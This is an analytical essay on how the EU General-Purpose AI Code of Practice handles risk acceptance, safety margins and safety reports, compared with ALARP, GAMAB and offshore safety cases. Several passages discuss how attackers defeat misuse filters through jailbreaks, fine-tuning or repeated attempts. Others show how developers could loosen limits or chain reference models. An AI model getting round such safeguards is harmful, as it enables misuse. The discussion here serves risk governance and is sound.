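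Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep records of their key decisions on systemic risk and provide them to the AI Office on request. This helps only if officials know enough about a model to ask about it, and the records need not amount to a finished justification. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report, including an argument for why the model is safe to deploy, whenever they put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers disclose such a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, including in their reports under the Code.

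## How does a developer decide that a risk is acceptable?

A developer has to judge a model's risks before it can justify them in a Model Report. Commitments 2 to 4 of the safety chapter set out the steps in some detail but leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

The developer first reviews its list of possible risks and identifies which are systemic, considering, for instance, whether the harm could happen faster than anyone could respond or be impossible to reverse. The four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) always count as systemic.

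Measure 2.2 requires developers to write scenarios of how each risk might come about. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests frontier models, includes several. In one, a person with basic knowledge of biology follows a model's step-by-step guidance and develops a dangerous pathogen. A scenario like this helps staff choose tests. They need to know whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work, which a multiple-choice biology exam would not show.

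Staff then gather background information, such as research papers and forecasts, and evaluate the model. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, to catch behaviour nobody thought to look for. Under Measure 3.3, staff also model the risk by tracing how the model could lead to harm. For the pathogen, they might ask at which stages (getting materials, growing the organism, releasing it) the model would make a real difference.

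Under Measure 3.4, developers estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Henry Papadatos's AI Frontiers article *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes risk modelling and estimation as a major advance. Companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. The estimate still depends heavily on judgement because, as METR warns, benchmark scores do not clearly indicate a model's capacity for real-world harm.

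### Three conditions on a tier

The developer also needs a limit to compare these findings with. Under Measure 4.1 this is normally a systemic risk tier, and a developer's tiers for each risk must meet three conditions:

- The developer defines them by the model's capabilities. It may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or estimates of risk.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not reached.

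METR offers a cyber tier that meets the first two conditions. A model reaches it when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A second tier begins at 40 hours, so a company whose model had passed the first would still have a higher limit to apply.

Other risks are harder to measure. A model reaches METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons if it significantly helps non-experts towards a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Nobody can test that directly, so METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does as well on biology benchmarks as three models whose developers had already taken precautions. For harmful manipulation, METR leaves companies to define the tier. They must define one because manipulation is among the Code's four specified risks, and Measure 4.1 allows criteria other than tiers only for risks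 outside those four.

Reaching a tier does not necessarily rule out release. In its Framework, the developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when its models will first exceed the highest tier they have already reached, which should give it time to prepare those safeguards.

### The safety margin

A developer cannot simply check whether a test score is below a tier. It has to leave a safety margin that takes account of three sources of uncertainty:

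- the sources of the risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, since testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, which people may get round or switch off.

In this invented example, a company uses a hacking test marked out of 100. A model that scores 60 or more falls in a risk tier that the company's Framework treats as unacceptable without special safeguards. A new model scores 48.

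| Invented example | Points |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 48 |
| Allowance for measurement error | 4 |
| Allowance for under-elicitation | 5 |
| Allowance for later capability gains | 4 |
| Score with safety margin | 61 |

The raw score is 12 points below the tier and would pass. With the margin, the score is 61, so the company has to treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

Each allowance needs evidence. If users got six more points out of the company's previous model than its testers had, an allowance of five for under-elicitation looks too small. A company that searched for an independent external evaluator and found nobody qualified must also account for the extra uncertainty. The allowance for later gains is probably the hardest to set. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), rapid progress in capabilities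 has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk.

Two companies could also run the same test, make the same allowances and reach opposite decisions because they combined the allowances differently. Adding them assumes that the score is too low for all three reasons at once. Statisticians usually combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives √(4² + 5² + 4²), or about 7.5. The score is then 55.5, which passes.

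Adding the allowances together is easier to defend here, because two of them do not cover random errors. Poor elicitation can only make a measured score too low, and the company expects later improvements to raise the score. But Samwald and colleagues do not prescribe a method, or even require the margin to be a number. METR's template repeats the three sources of uncertainty and gives no figures. A developer that copied the template would still have to provide details of its margins in each Model Report.

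### What a safeguard changes

At 61, the company cannot release the model as it stands. Under Measure 4.2 it must add safeguards and repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. The same applies if the company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Some safeguards reduce what the model can do. The company might remove material about hacking from the training data and retrain the model. If the new version scored 41, the same margin would bring the score to 54, and the model would pass.

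Other safeguards leave the capability in place and make it harder to use. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking does not change the model's score, so the company must still treat the model as being in the tier and show that the filter makes the risk acceptable. Suppose its Framework accepts such a model if the filter blocks at least 90 per cent of skilled attackers' attempts. In testing, the filter blocks 970 out of 1,000, or 97 per cent. The company subtracts one percentage point for sampling error, two for attackers who are better than its testers and three for tricks that people will discover later. That leaves 91 per cent, so the company can proceed.

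Appendix 3.3 sets the standard of proof for the filter. Testers must try to defeat it using state-of-the-art techniques. They might use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, or fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it stops refusing. They have to take into account:

- how far the safeguard works as planned;
- how far people have circumvented, disabled or subverted it;
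- how likely its effectiveness is to change.

The more a decision depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the testing must be. In the example, everything depends on the filter, so a brief check would not be enough. For its chemical and biological tier, METR suggests verifying that thousands of hours of attacks by testers do not produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many requests.

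Even a well-tested block rate can mislead, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^50). If the company closes accounts after three attempts, the chance falls to about 9 per cent per account, though an attacker can open more accounts. A criterion of "90 per cent blocked" therefore means little unless the company also explains what happens to people who keep trying.

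The filter also works only while the company controls access to the model. If the company published the model's parameters, anyone could run it without the filter. Measure 5.1 requires developers to take their release strategy into account when they choose safeguards.

### Developers set their own limits

The company in the example started its tier at 60, but it could have started it at 70 with a justification. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept. But it argues that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release, because they have to set it in advance.

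A developer could still loosen its limit after seeing a model's results. Developers may update their Frameworks, and the rule that a company must approve its Framework two weeks before release does not mention updates. A company whose model came out at 61 could raise its tier to 65, explain why in a changelog and send the AI Office the new version within five business days. It would have to argue that the looser limit was still state of the art, and officials would see that the change came after the result.

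Risk limits can change quickly even when the organization setting them has no product to launch. In August 2025, METR's template had a tier for automating AI research that started at projects that take human experts eight hours. By November, METR had raised the starting point to 40 hours.

Regulators in other industries sometimes set the limit on acceptable risk themselves. Papadatos's article in AI Frontiers gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Papadatos wants future AI rules to set explicit thresholds too, but concedes that these are hard to define for every risk while the methods are so new.

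The concession is reasonable, because aviation regulators can compare their figure with a long record of flights and accidents, and no comparable record exists for AI-assisted pandemics. But a regulator could cap the risk without specifying which test scores are safe. For example, the August version of METR's template quotes another framework's limit of a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Companies would still estimate the risk themselves, but they would all have to meet the same limit.

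*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules against definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. It also argues that developers do not have to disclose important choices as choices, such as what "safe" means or when to stop testing. The point about comparison is sound, especially since the drafters dropped the idea of a common scale for tiers. The point about disclosure is overstated for signatories, because they must describe and justify their acceptance criteria in their Frameworks. It is more convincing for the decision to stop testing, which no measure expressly requires them to explain.

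### Estimates in words

Under Measure 3.4, a developer may express its estimates entirely in words. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" and "critical" as examples of a risk score, and "unlikely" combined with "high" impact as an example of a risk matrix.

Words like "unlikely" can hide large disagreements. Two managers might both call an attack "unlikely" when one means a one-in-ten chance each year and the other means one in a thousand. If the attack would cost €100 billion, the expected yearly loss is €10 billion by the first manager's estimate and €100 million by the second's. Both could approve the same report without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

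A wide numerical range with stated assumptions would show the uncertainty in an estimate and still reveal the disagreement. People usually defend verbal estimates on the grounds that figures with little data behind them look more precise than they are, but that is a good reason only to avoid a single exact number.

The estimate might also have little influence on the decision. Developers must take it into account, but they can define their tiers by capabilities alone. A company could estimate a worrying probability of harm for a model that was well below its tier. Measure 4.1 does not specify whether the estimate or the tier should prevail.

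### Adding the risks together

The developer must judge each risk and also decide whether the model's "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. METR notes that the Code requires a process for deciding this but does not prescribe one. One option METR mentions is to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its impact. That would put different risks on one scale, but the developer would still have to decide how to combine them and how high a total to accept.

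In another invented case, a company accepts a yearly chance of disaster of up to 3 per cent from each of the four specified risks and estimates each at 2 per cent, so all four pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8 per cent. If the four disasters could only happen together, it would be 2 per cent. The company therefore needs to set a limit for the total and judge how the risks are connected. Independence is hard to assume, since Appendix 1 tells developers to consider whether one risk could trigger others.

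The overall figure also leaves out risk that builds up across companies. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the AI Act for tying systemic risk to the capabilities of individual advanced models. It describes failures that involve several models at once, such as when many institutions rely on models trained on similar data and all make the same mistake. Developers do have to consider how their model interacts with others, but each applies its criteria only to its own model. Five companies could each accept a small chance of the same kind of disaster without any of them having to decide whether the combined chance was acceptable.

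### The duty to justify the limits

The main check on this freedom is point (3) of Measure 4.1, which requires the developer to justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. To comply, the company in the hacking example would have to explain why a model just below 60 is unlikely to enable a major attack and why a filter that blocks 90 per cent of attempts is good enough, rather than just state the two numbers.

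The glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that developers use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which could be circular. If "acceptable" meant only "within the developer's criteria", developers could meet their duty to ensure that risks are acceptable by setting any limit at all.

The chapter gives grounds to reject that reading. Tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary ties to the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Framework must be state of the art, and under the recitals, officials and companies should interpret every measure in light of the same purpose. The AI Office could therefore reject a hacking tier that began at 95 if models became dangerous long before that. It would have a much harder time showing that the tier should begin at 60 rather than 65.

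The duty also ends once a risk is acceptable under the developer's criteria. The developer does not have to show that reducing the risk further would be impractical, as it would under the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable".

### Guidance from the AI Office

Developers have little official guidance on where to set their limits. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows what such guidance might look like. It analyses the wording and purpose of Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. The Commission does not appear to have published an equivalent for Commitment 4, although companies arguably need guidance on setting tiers more than they need it on allocating responsibility.

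Other official research covers related questions. The European Commission (2025) commissioned six studies from outside experts on which models count as general-purpose and when they might pose systemic risks. These studies help decide who must follow the rules. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work by AI Office staff and Commission scientists on how to learn enough about risks without overburdening developers. The Commission admits there that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps.

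The AI Office has been more specific about "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company advance its models' capabilities in response to competitors releasing potentially unsafe models. The rationale is that another dangerous model adds little risk if one is already available. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

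The argument for such clauses has some basis in the Code, which exempts a model from its security rules if a more capable one is freely available to download. But Measure 4.1 concerns the risks from the developer's own model. If companies could routinely rely on marginal risk, two rivals could each cite the other's latest release as a reason to relax their limits, and keep doing so as their models became more dangerous.

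## How does this test differ from reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable?

A developer that follows the Code can stop adding safeguards once its model's risks meet the developer's own acceptance criteria. British safety law, by contrast, requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, even if people would already tolerate the risk. Safety engineers call the result ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

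### The coal mine test

The standard wording comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, mine owners had an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of underground roadways. According to the legal charity CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been "reasonably practicable".

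Lord Justice Asquith explained what "reasonably practicable" meant in a passage that barristers at Old Square Chambers call the classic statement of the test. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff, gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. In harder cases, staff presume that the employer will adopt the measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

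HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, reduced the exercise to two questions for operators of major chemical sites: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

### Three regions of risk

British employers also face an upper limit on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE sorts risks into three regions and suggests boundaries between them based on one person's yearly risk of death.

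| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the two boundaries | Keep the risk ALARP and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep the risk under control and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

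HSE separately suggests that the chance of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. It treats all these figures as guidelines that inspectors should apply with common sense.

The upper limits rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, roughly one-twentieth of the limit for workers. The limit alone would not have required building firms to improve safety further, but ALARP required them to take any further precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

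### What a safety measure is worth

To compare a cost with a risk, analysts put a money value on the harm that a measure would prevent. UKOPA, the British pipeline operators' association, gives the example of a chemical plant in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views. An explosion at the plant would kill 20 people and injure 240, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, eliminating the risk was worth £8,200. The checklist multiplies this by 10 to allow for gross disproportion, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

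The money values are now higher. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the average cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Counting only the deaths, and ignoring inflation and discounting, the sum is:

- Expected deaths over the plant's life: 20 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005
- Value of preventing them: 0.005 × £2,264,000 = £11,320
- Spending limit with a factor of 10: £113,200

Suppose a £60,000 valve would eliminate the risk. The company must install it, even though it costs about five times the benefit. The company could refuse to spend £500,000 on rebuilding the plant, since that is 44 times the benefit, unless established good practice required the rebuild.

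The result depends heavily on the factor of 10, and there is no formula for choosing that factor. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the limit falls to about £34,000 and the company can refuse to install the valve. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends 10 for pipelines unless an operator has already established its own figure.

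### Where the Code's duty ends

Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer's duty to add safeguards ends once its model's risks are acceptable and likely to stay so. Commitment 5 fits this reading, since it defines the purpose of safety mitigations as ensuring that the risks are acceptable.

Suppose the company whose filter against hacking requests met its criterion with one percentage point to spare could also hire a team to review suspicious accounts. The team would cut the yearly chance of a €2 billion attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, reducing expected losses by €10 million a year. Under ALARP with a factor of 10, the company would have to hire the team if it cost €4 million or €50 million a year, but could refuse if it cost €150 million. Under Measure 4.2, it could refuse at any price because the risk already meets the criterion.

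The company also doesn't have to mention the review team in its Model Report, which covers the safeguards the company has or plans but not the ones it rejected. Officials could read the whole report without learning that a cheap improvement was available.

With a fixed limit, developers know when they have done enough, and a strict limit can leave less risk than ALARP would. But ALARP applies below limits that a regulator has proposed, whereas under the Code each developer sets its own. If a developer sets its limit too high, it has no general duty to reduce the risk further.

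ALARP could sometimes be more lenient than the Code for AI companies. HSE's draft checklist lets a company count lost business as a cost, but if the business is only postponed, the company can count little more than the interest. Rivals may overtake a new AI model within months, so its developer could argue that revenue lost to a delay is lost permanently. If the model earned €200 million a month, a safeguard that delayed its release by a month would cost €200 million in revenue, plus the cost of building it. Under the Code, a developer cannot use that loss to excuse a risk that fails its criteria.

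### Other pressure to reduce risk

Parts of the Code could still push a developer to reduce risk further than its own limit requires. Recital (a) is probably the most useful of these to a regulator. Under it, appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means. A risk can be acceptable without being conclusively ruled out, so the AI Office could argue that a developer whose risk is acceptable but whose filter is outdated should install a better one.

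The argument is weaker for the safeguards themselves. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, draw out their capabilities, estimate risks and test safeguards, but Measure 5.1 requires only that the safeguards be "appropriate", including "sufficiently robust" against attack. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A developer could argue that a second safeguard is unnecessary because the first has already made the risk acceptable.

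The duty to keep the Framework state of the art also covers the acceptance criteria, which creates a slower pressure to reduce risk. If other companies learn to block 99 per cent of attacks, a developer will find it harder to defend a criterion of 90 per cent at its next yearly review. Over several years the criteria themselves could become stricter, much as good practice does under ALARP.

HSE calls a rule that everyone must use the latest controls a "technology-based" criterion and warns that such rules often ignore cost. Its example is a rule making furniture manufacturers keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines. HSE also does not treat a control as reasonably practicable just because a few leading firms have adopted it. Read strictly, the Code's state-of-the-art duties could therefore require more than ALARP in some cases.

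Under recital (c), the effort that goes into assessing and mitigating a risk should be proportionate to its size. This supports asking more of a developer whose model is more dangerous and little of one whose remaining risk is small. The recital does not mention gross disproportion or put the burden of proof on a developer that rejects a safeguard.

Recital (g) includes the precautionary principle and calls for extrapolating from current trends. This may lengthen a developer's list of risks, but it doesn't change when the developer can stop reducing them.

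Officials may have a better argument in the AI Act itself than in the recitals. Article 55(1) requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and does not state that mitigation ends at an acceptable level. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could in principle demand more than the Code does.

### The first draft was closer to ALARP

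Under Measure 12 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers would have matched their safeguards to each level of risk to keep systemic risks below "an intolerable level", and described how they would minimise risk "beyond that". This resembles HSE's scheme, which sets an upper limit and calls for further reduction below it. The final chapter has no equivalent of the provision on further reduction.

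Taken literally, "minimised" is stricter than ALARP because it allows no exception for cost. The drafters added a cost exception in their principles, under which no measure should impose a burden "excessive in relation to the end sought". But Measure 12 only required a developer to describe how it would minimise risk, not to prove that each safeguard it rejected would have cost too much.

The first draft also gave cost-benefit analysis a role. Under Measure 14.2, a developer could set out in its Framework when it would go ahead with a model it would otherwise have held back, for example because of better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis. Under Measure 13.5, the developer would have included any such analysis in its report.

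The test in Measure 14.2 resembles ALARP but could have had the opposite effect. An ALARP calculation compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, to decide whether the company must add it. Under Measure 14.2, a developer could have weighed the benefits of releasing a model against its dangers, to justify a release that its own rules would otherwise have blocked. According to HSE's draft checklist, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. Measure 14.2 had no such restriction, although Measure 12 would still have required safeguards designed to keep risk below the intolerable level.

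Dropping the analysis therefore closed a possible loophole. The drafters could have kept the duty to minimise risk without it.

### "Reasonably practicable" in EU law

EU law did not rule out a British-style test. EU Directive 89/391 requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and the European Commission argued in court that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in Britain's main workplace safety law gave employers an escape clause. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case, Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05), on 14 June 2007, as Agence Europe's *Court accepts "reasonably practicable" qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007) reported.

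According to the case summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the court reasoned mainly that the directive imposes a general duty of safety without specifying a form of liability, so it does not make employers liable for accidents that are not their fault. The Commission had failed to show that the British clause fell short of the directive.

The ruling was a narrow win for ALARP. The judges did not make it an EU standard, and McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, attributed the result to the Commission's failure to make a clear, evidence-based argument and suggested that the dispute might continue. But the ruling makes it hard to argue that EU law forbids a duty limited by what is reasonably practicable. The Code's drafters could probably have used such a duty, but they do not mention the idea in their published notes.

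### Comparing a new model with an old one

The Code also has a shortcut that resembles a different safety rule, GAMAB, which French railway engineers use. The name stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". The rule requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an existing system that does the same job. Engineers can then rely on the older system's record instead of deciding from first principles how much risk is acceptable.

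Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer compare its model with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
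- the developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reason to believe, that would mean a material increase in risk.

The developer gains little from this comparison beyond exemptions from outside evaluation and six-monthly updates. It must still apply its acceptance criteria and justify the comparison in a Model Report. Engineers use GAMAB to decide whether a system is safe enough, whereas Appendix 2 mainly reduces how much checking a model gets.

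Appendix 2 is stricter than GAMAB in one respect, because a developer compares each risk separately. It cannot offset a model's greater skill at hacking with the model's lesser knowledge of biology. GAMAB compares risk "globally", so a railway can offset a slightly higher risk of fire with a lower risk of collision.

The choice of reference is the weaker part. A railway's reference system has normally carried passengers for years. A developer can use any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if nobody assessed it under the Code. The developer must have enough information about the model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

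Small increases could also add up. Suppose outside experts test a model that scores 30 on a hacking benchmark. Its successor scores 31, and the developer treats the extra point as negligible. The next model scores 32, and the developer compares it with the one that scored 31, so the increase again counts as negligible. After ten such steps the score is 40, and no outsider has had to test any of the ten newer models before release.

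A strict reading of Appendix 2.1 would prevent this. Unless it predates the Code, a reference model must have completed the "full" risk assessment process. Appendix 2.2 refers to parts of that process that a developer may have skipped for a similarly safe model. If skipping them makes the process less than full, the model that scored 31 cannot serve as a reference, and the developer has to compare each new model with the one that outsiders tested. A developer could reply that the process is full once it has done everything required for that model, allowing for permitted exemptions. The text supports either reading, and the AI Office could settle the matter in guidance.

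Other clauses limit the damage even on the looser reading. Developers must build in a wide enough safety margin when they are unsure about a comparison, and their risk tiers still apply. With a tier at 60 and the 13-point margin from the earlier hacking example, the company would have to stop treating its models as below the tier once one scored 47. But by then the score would have risen by 17 points without the company having to get an outside test. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, which is a long time if the reason is a newly discovered danger.

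### When nobody knows the probability

ALARP may suit chemical plants better than AI models, because an analyst can estimate how often a pipe fails. To calculate the value of a safeguard, a company needs to know the risk with and without it, and AI developers have no long accident record from which to estimate either.

In the review team example, halving the chance of an attack from 1 in 100 was worth €10 million a year. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, halving it would be worth only €100,000. The same €4 million team would then cost 40 times its benefit, and the company could refuse to hire it. A company could therefore avoid the expense just by choosing the lower estimate.

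HSE's draft checklist deals with milder versions of this problem. If the inputs to a calculation could be wrong by a factor of 3, a measure that exceeds the spending limit by less than that factor is not convincingly impracticable. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, the same approach would mean that a company could almost never justify rejecting a measure as too expensive. The company would then have no clear point at which it had done enough, although HSE rejects the idea that ALARP requires every possible control.

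Supporters of ALARP can answer that it has never depended mainly on calculation. HSE settles most cases by comparing an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. For new technology, its staff apply whatever good practice exists and then consider what more the employer could do, often using professional judgement alone. UKOPA's guide directs pipeline operators to the precautionary principle if they cannot assess a measure's benefit with enough certainty, so doubt about the benefit alone does not justify rejecting the measure.

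HSE can also assess a risk when its probability is unknown. Its staff construct a credible scenario and make assumptions about how likely and how harmful it would be. For example, they might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and control it as one. An AI developer could likewise assume that a model with certain biological skills would help someone build a weapon, and ask which safeguards were practicable.

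The concept of good practice is harder to apply under the Code. HSE recognises good practice after discussions with employers, unions and others, while the Code defines "best practice" as what developers of the most capable models accept among themselves. If all these developers neglected the same precaution, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

The lack of probabilities is a good reason not to decide close cases by a formula, but a much weaker reason to skip HSE's two questions. A developer can see that a cheap filter would stop a known method of attack without knowing how many attackers will try it. Its risk estimates under Measure 3.4 would also give it some of the information it needs. If developers had to list the safeguards they considered and rejected, with a reason for each, the AI Office could challenge weak reasons without having to agree with developers on the odds of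 a catastrophe.

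## How do the Framework and Model Report compare with older safety regimes?

Signatories of the Code divide their safety reasoning between two documents. The Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk in general, and each Model Report applies that approach to one model. Offshore oil companies and chemical manufacturers similarly have a safety management system (the company's standing policies, roles and procedures for controlling hazards) and a safety case or "safety report" for each site. But their regulators must examine each site's document before operation begins, and offshore regulators must also accept it.

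### The company-wide half

Under Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Framework contains the reasoning that applies to all of a developer's models, including its acceptance criteria, the safeguards it would need at each risk tier and who is responsible for managing risk. The developer also chooses "trigger points" for quick extra tests on a model, which might be each doubling of training compute or the first time the model gets internet access.

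A new signatory must meet the two-week deadline before release and also approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model. The four-week deadline will often come first. In the earlier example of a release on 1 February 2027, if the model passed the compute threshold on 1 October 2026, the developer would have to notify the Commission by 15 October and approve its Framework by 12 November. The AI Office would have the Framework by 19 November, more than ten weeks before the release.

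Under Measure 1.3, the developer must then assess its Framework at least every 12 months, counting from the release. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. The assessment has two parts:

- Adequacy: whether the processes in the Framework suit the risks of the company's models, including how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months.
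- Adherence: whether the company did what its Framework promised. Staff must record each failure and the reason for it, and plan a remedy if it could happen again.

If a team skipped a trigger-point test to meet a launch date, the adherence assessment should record it, but the AI Office might not find out. Measure 1.4 gives the Office unredacted access to the Framework and its updates, but not to the assessments. The Office would probably learn of the skipped test only if the company changed its Framework as a result and explained why in the changelog, or if the Office asked for the company's records.

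### The offshore pair

The European Union's *Directive 2013/30/EU* (2013), known as the Offshore Safety Directive, grew out of a review that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon accident in the Gulf of Mexico. It requires an oil company to write a corporate policy for preventing major accidents. The company must also describe the management system it uses to carry out the policy, including how it handles equipment changes, emergencies and audits. The company then writes a "report on major hazards" for each installation.

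Britain, an EU member at the time, implemented the directive through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). Under these regulations, the document for each installation is a safety case. In it, the company must demonstrate that:

- its management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily;
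- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

The first two items have no close equivalent in a Model Report. An offshore company has to justify its management system in each installation's safety case. The AI Office receives a developer's Framework and Model Report and can read them together, but no measure expressly requires the developer to show in the Model Report that its company-wide processes are good enough for that model.

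Offshore companies also have a stronger duty to follow the safety procedures described in their safety cases, and can face criminal proceedings if they don't. They have a defence if following the procedure would have been less safe and they had no time to revise the safety case. They must also review each safety case at least every five years and normally send the regulator a summary of the results within 28 days. Developers assess their Frameworks more often but do not have to send the results to anyone outside the company.

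The largest difference is that offshore companies cannot decide for themselves what "acceptable" means. Under Article 2(8) of the EU's offshore directive, a risk is acceptable when the time, cost or effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. The company must also take account of the risk levels that best practice achieves.

In 2007, the Court of Justice declined to condemn Britain's "reasonably practicable" clause. Six years later, the EU's Offshore Safety Directive used the same test, known in Britain as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), to define acceptable risk for the offshore oil and gas industry, though it did not use the name. The Code's drafters could therefore have adopted a stricter EU definition of "acceptable", but did not.

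### What EU law calls a report

Onshore, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, such as chemical plants and fuel depots. It is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town contaminated by a cloud of dioxin from a chemical plant in 1976. Operators of "upper-tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities, must write a safety report.

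In the report, the operator must demonstrate that it has put an accident prevention policy and a safety management system into effect, identified possible accidents, taken the necessary measures to prevent them, and allowed for safety in the design, operation and maintenance of the plant. The report also gives officials the information they need to plan for emergencies and decide what can be built nearby.

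Both directives therefore use "report" for a document in which a company must demonstrate that it controls its hazards. In British waters, an offshore operator met the EU requirement for a report on major hazards by writing a safety case. Britain already had safety case regulations from 2005, and IMCA's *Revised UK Offshore Regulations*, a trade body's notice to marine contractors, said the main principles had not changed.

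HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* also lists offshore safety cases and onshore safety reports together, on a page about hazardous work that needs the regulator's permission.

The word "report" is therefore very weak evidence that a Model Report is less than a safety case. It is equally weak evidence that the drafters had these directives in mind, since companies also write reports that only list facts. It is better to compare what the company has to show and whom it has to convince.

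### Who has to be convinced

Under Article 6(5) of the directive, an offshore operator cannot start or continue operations until the regulator has accepted its report on major hazards. In Britain, the operator of a new production platform must normally send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before operations start. The regulator can ask for more information and require changes before accepting the safety case. If the regulator later orders revisions and finds them unacceptable, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must then stop operating.

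Acceptance means the authority has confirmed in writing that the report meets the directive's requirements, provided the company does what the report describes. The company remains responsible for controlling the hazards, which partly answers the common worry that approval would let a company blame the regulator after an accident. But acceptance still gives the regulator a veto over the start of operations, so it does not answer the complaint developers made to the Code's drafters.

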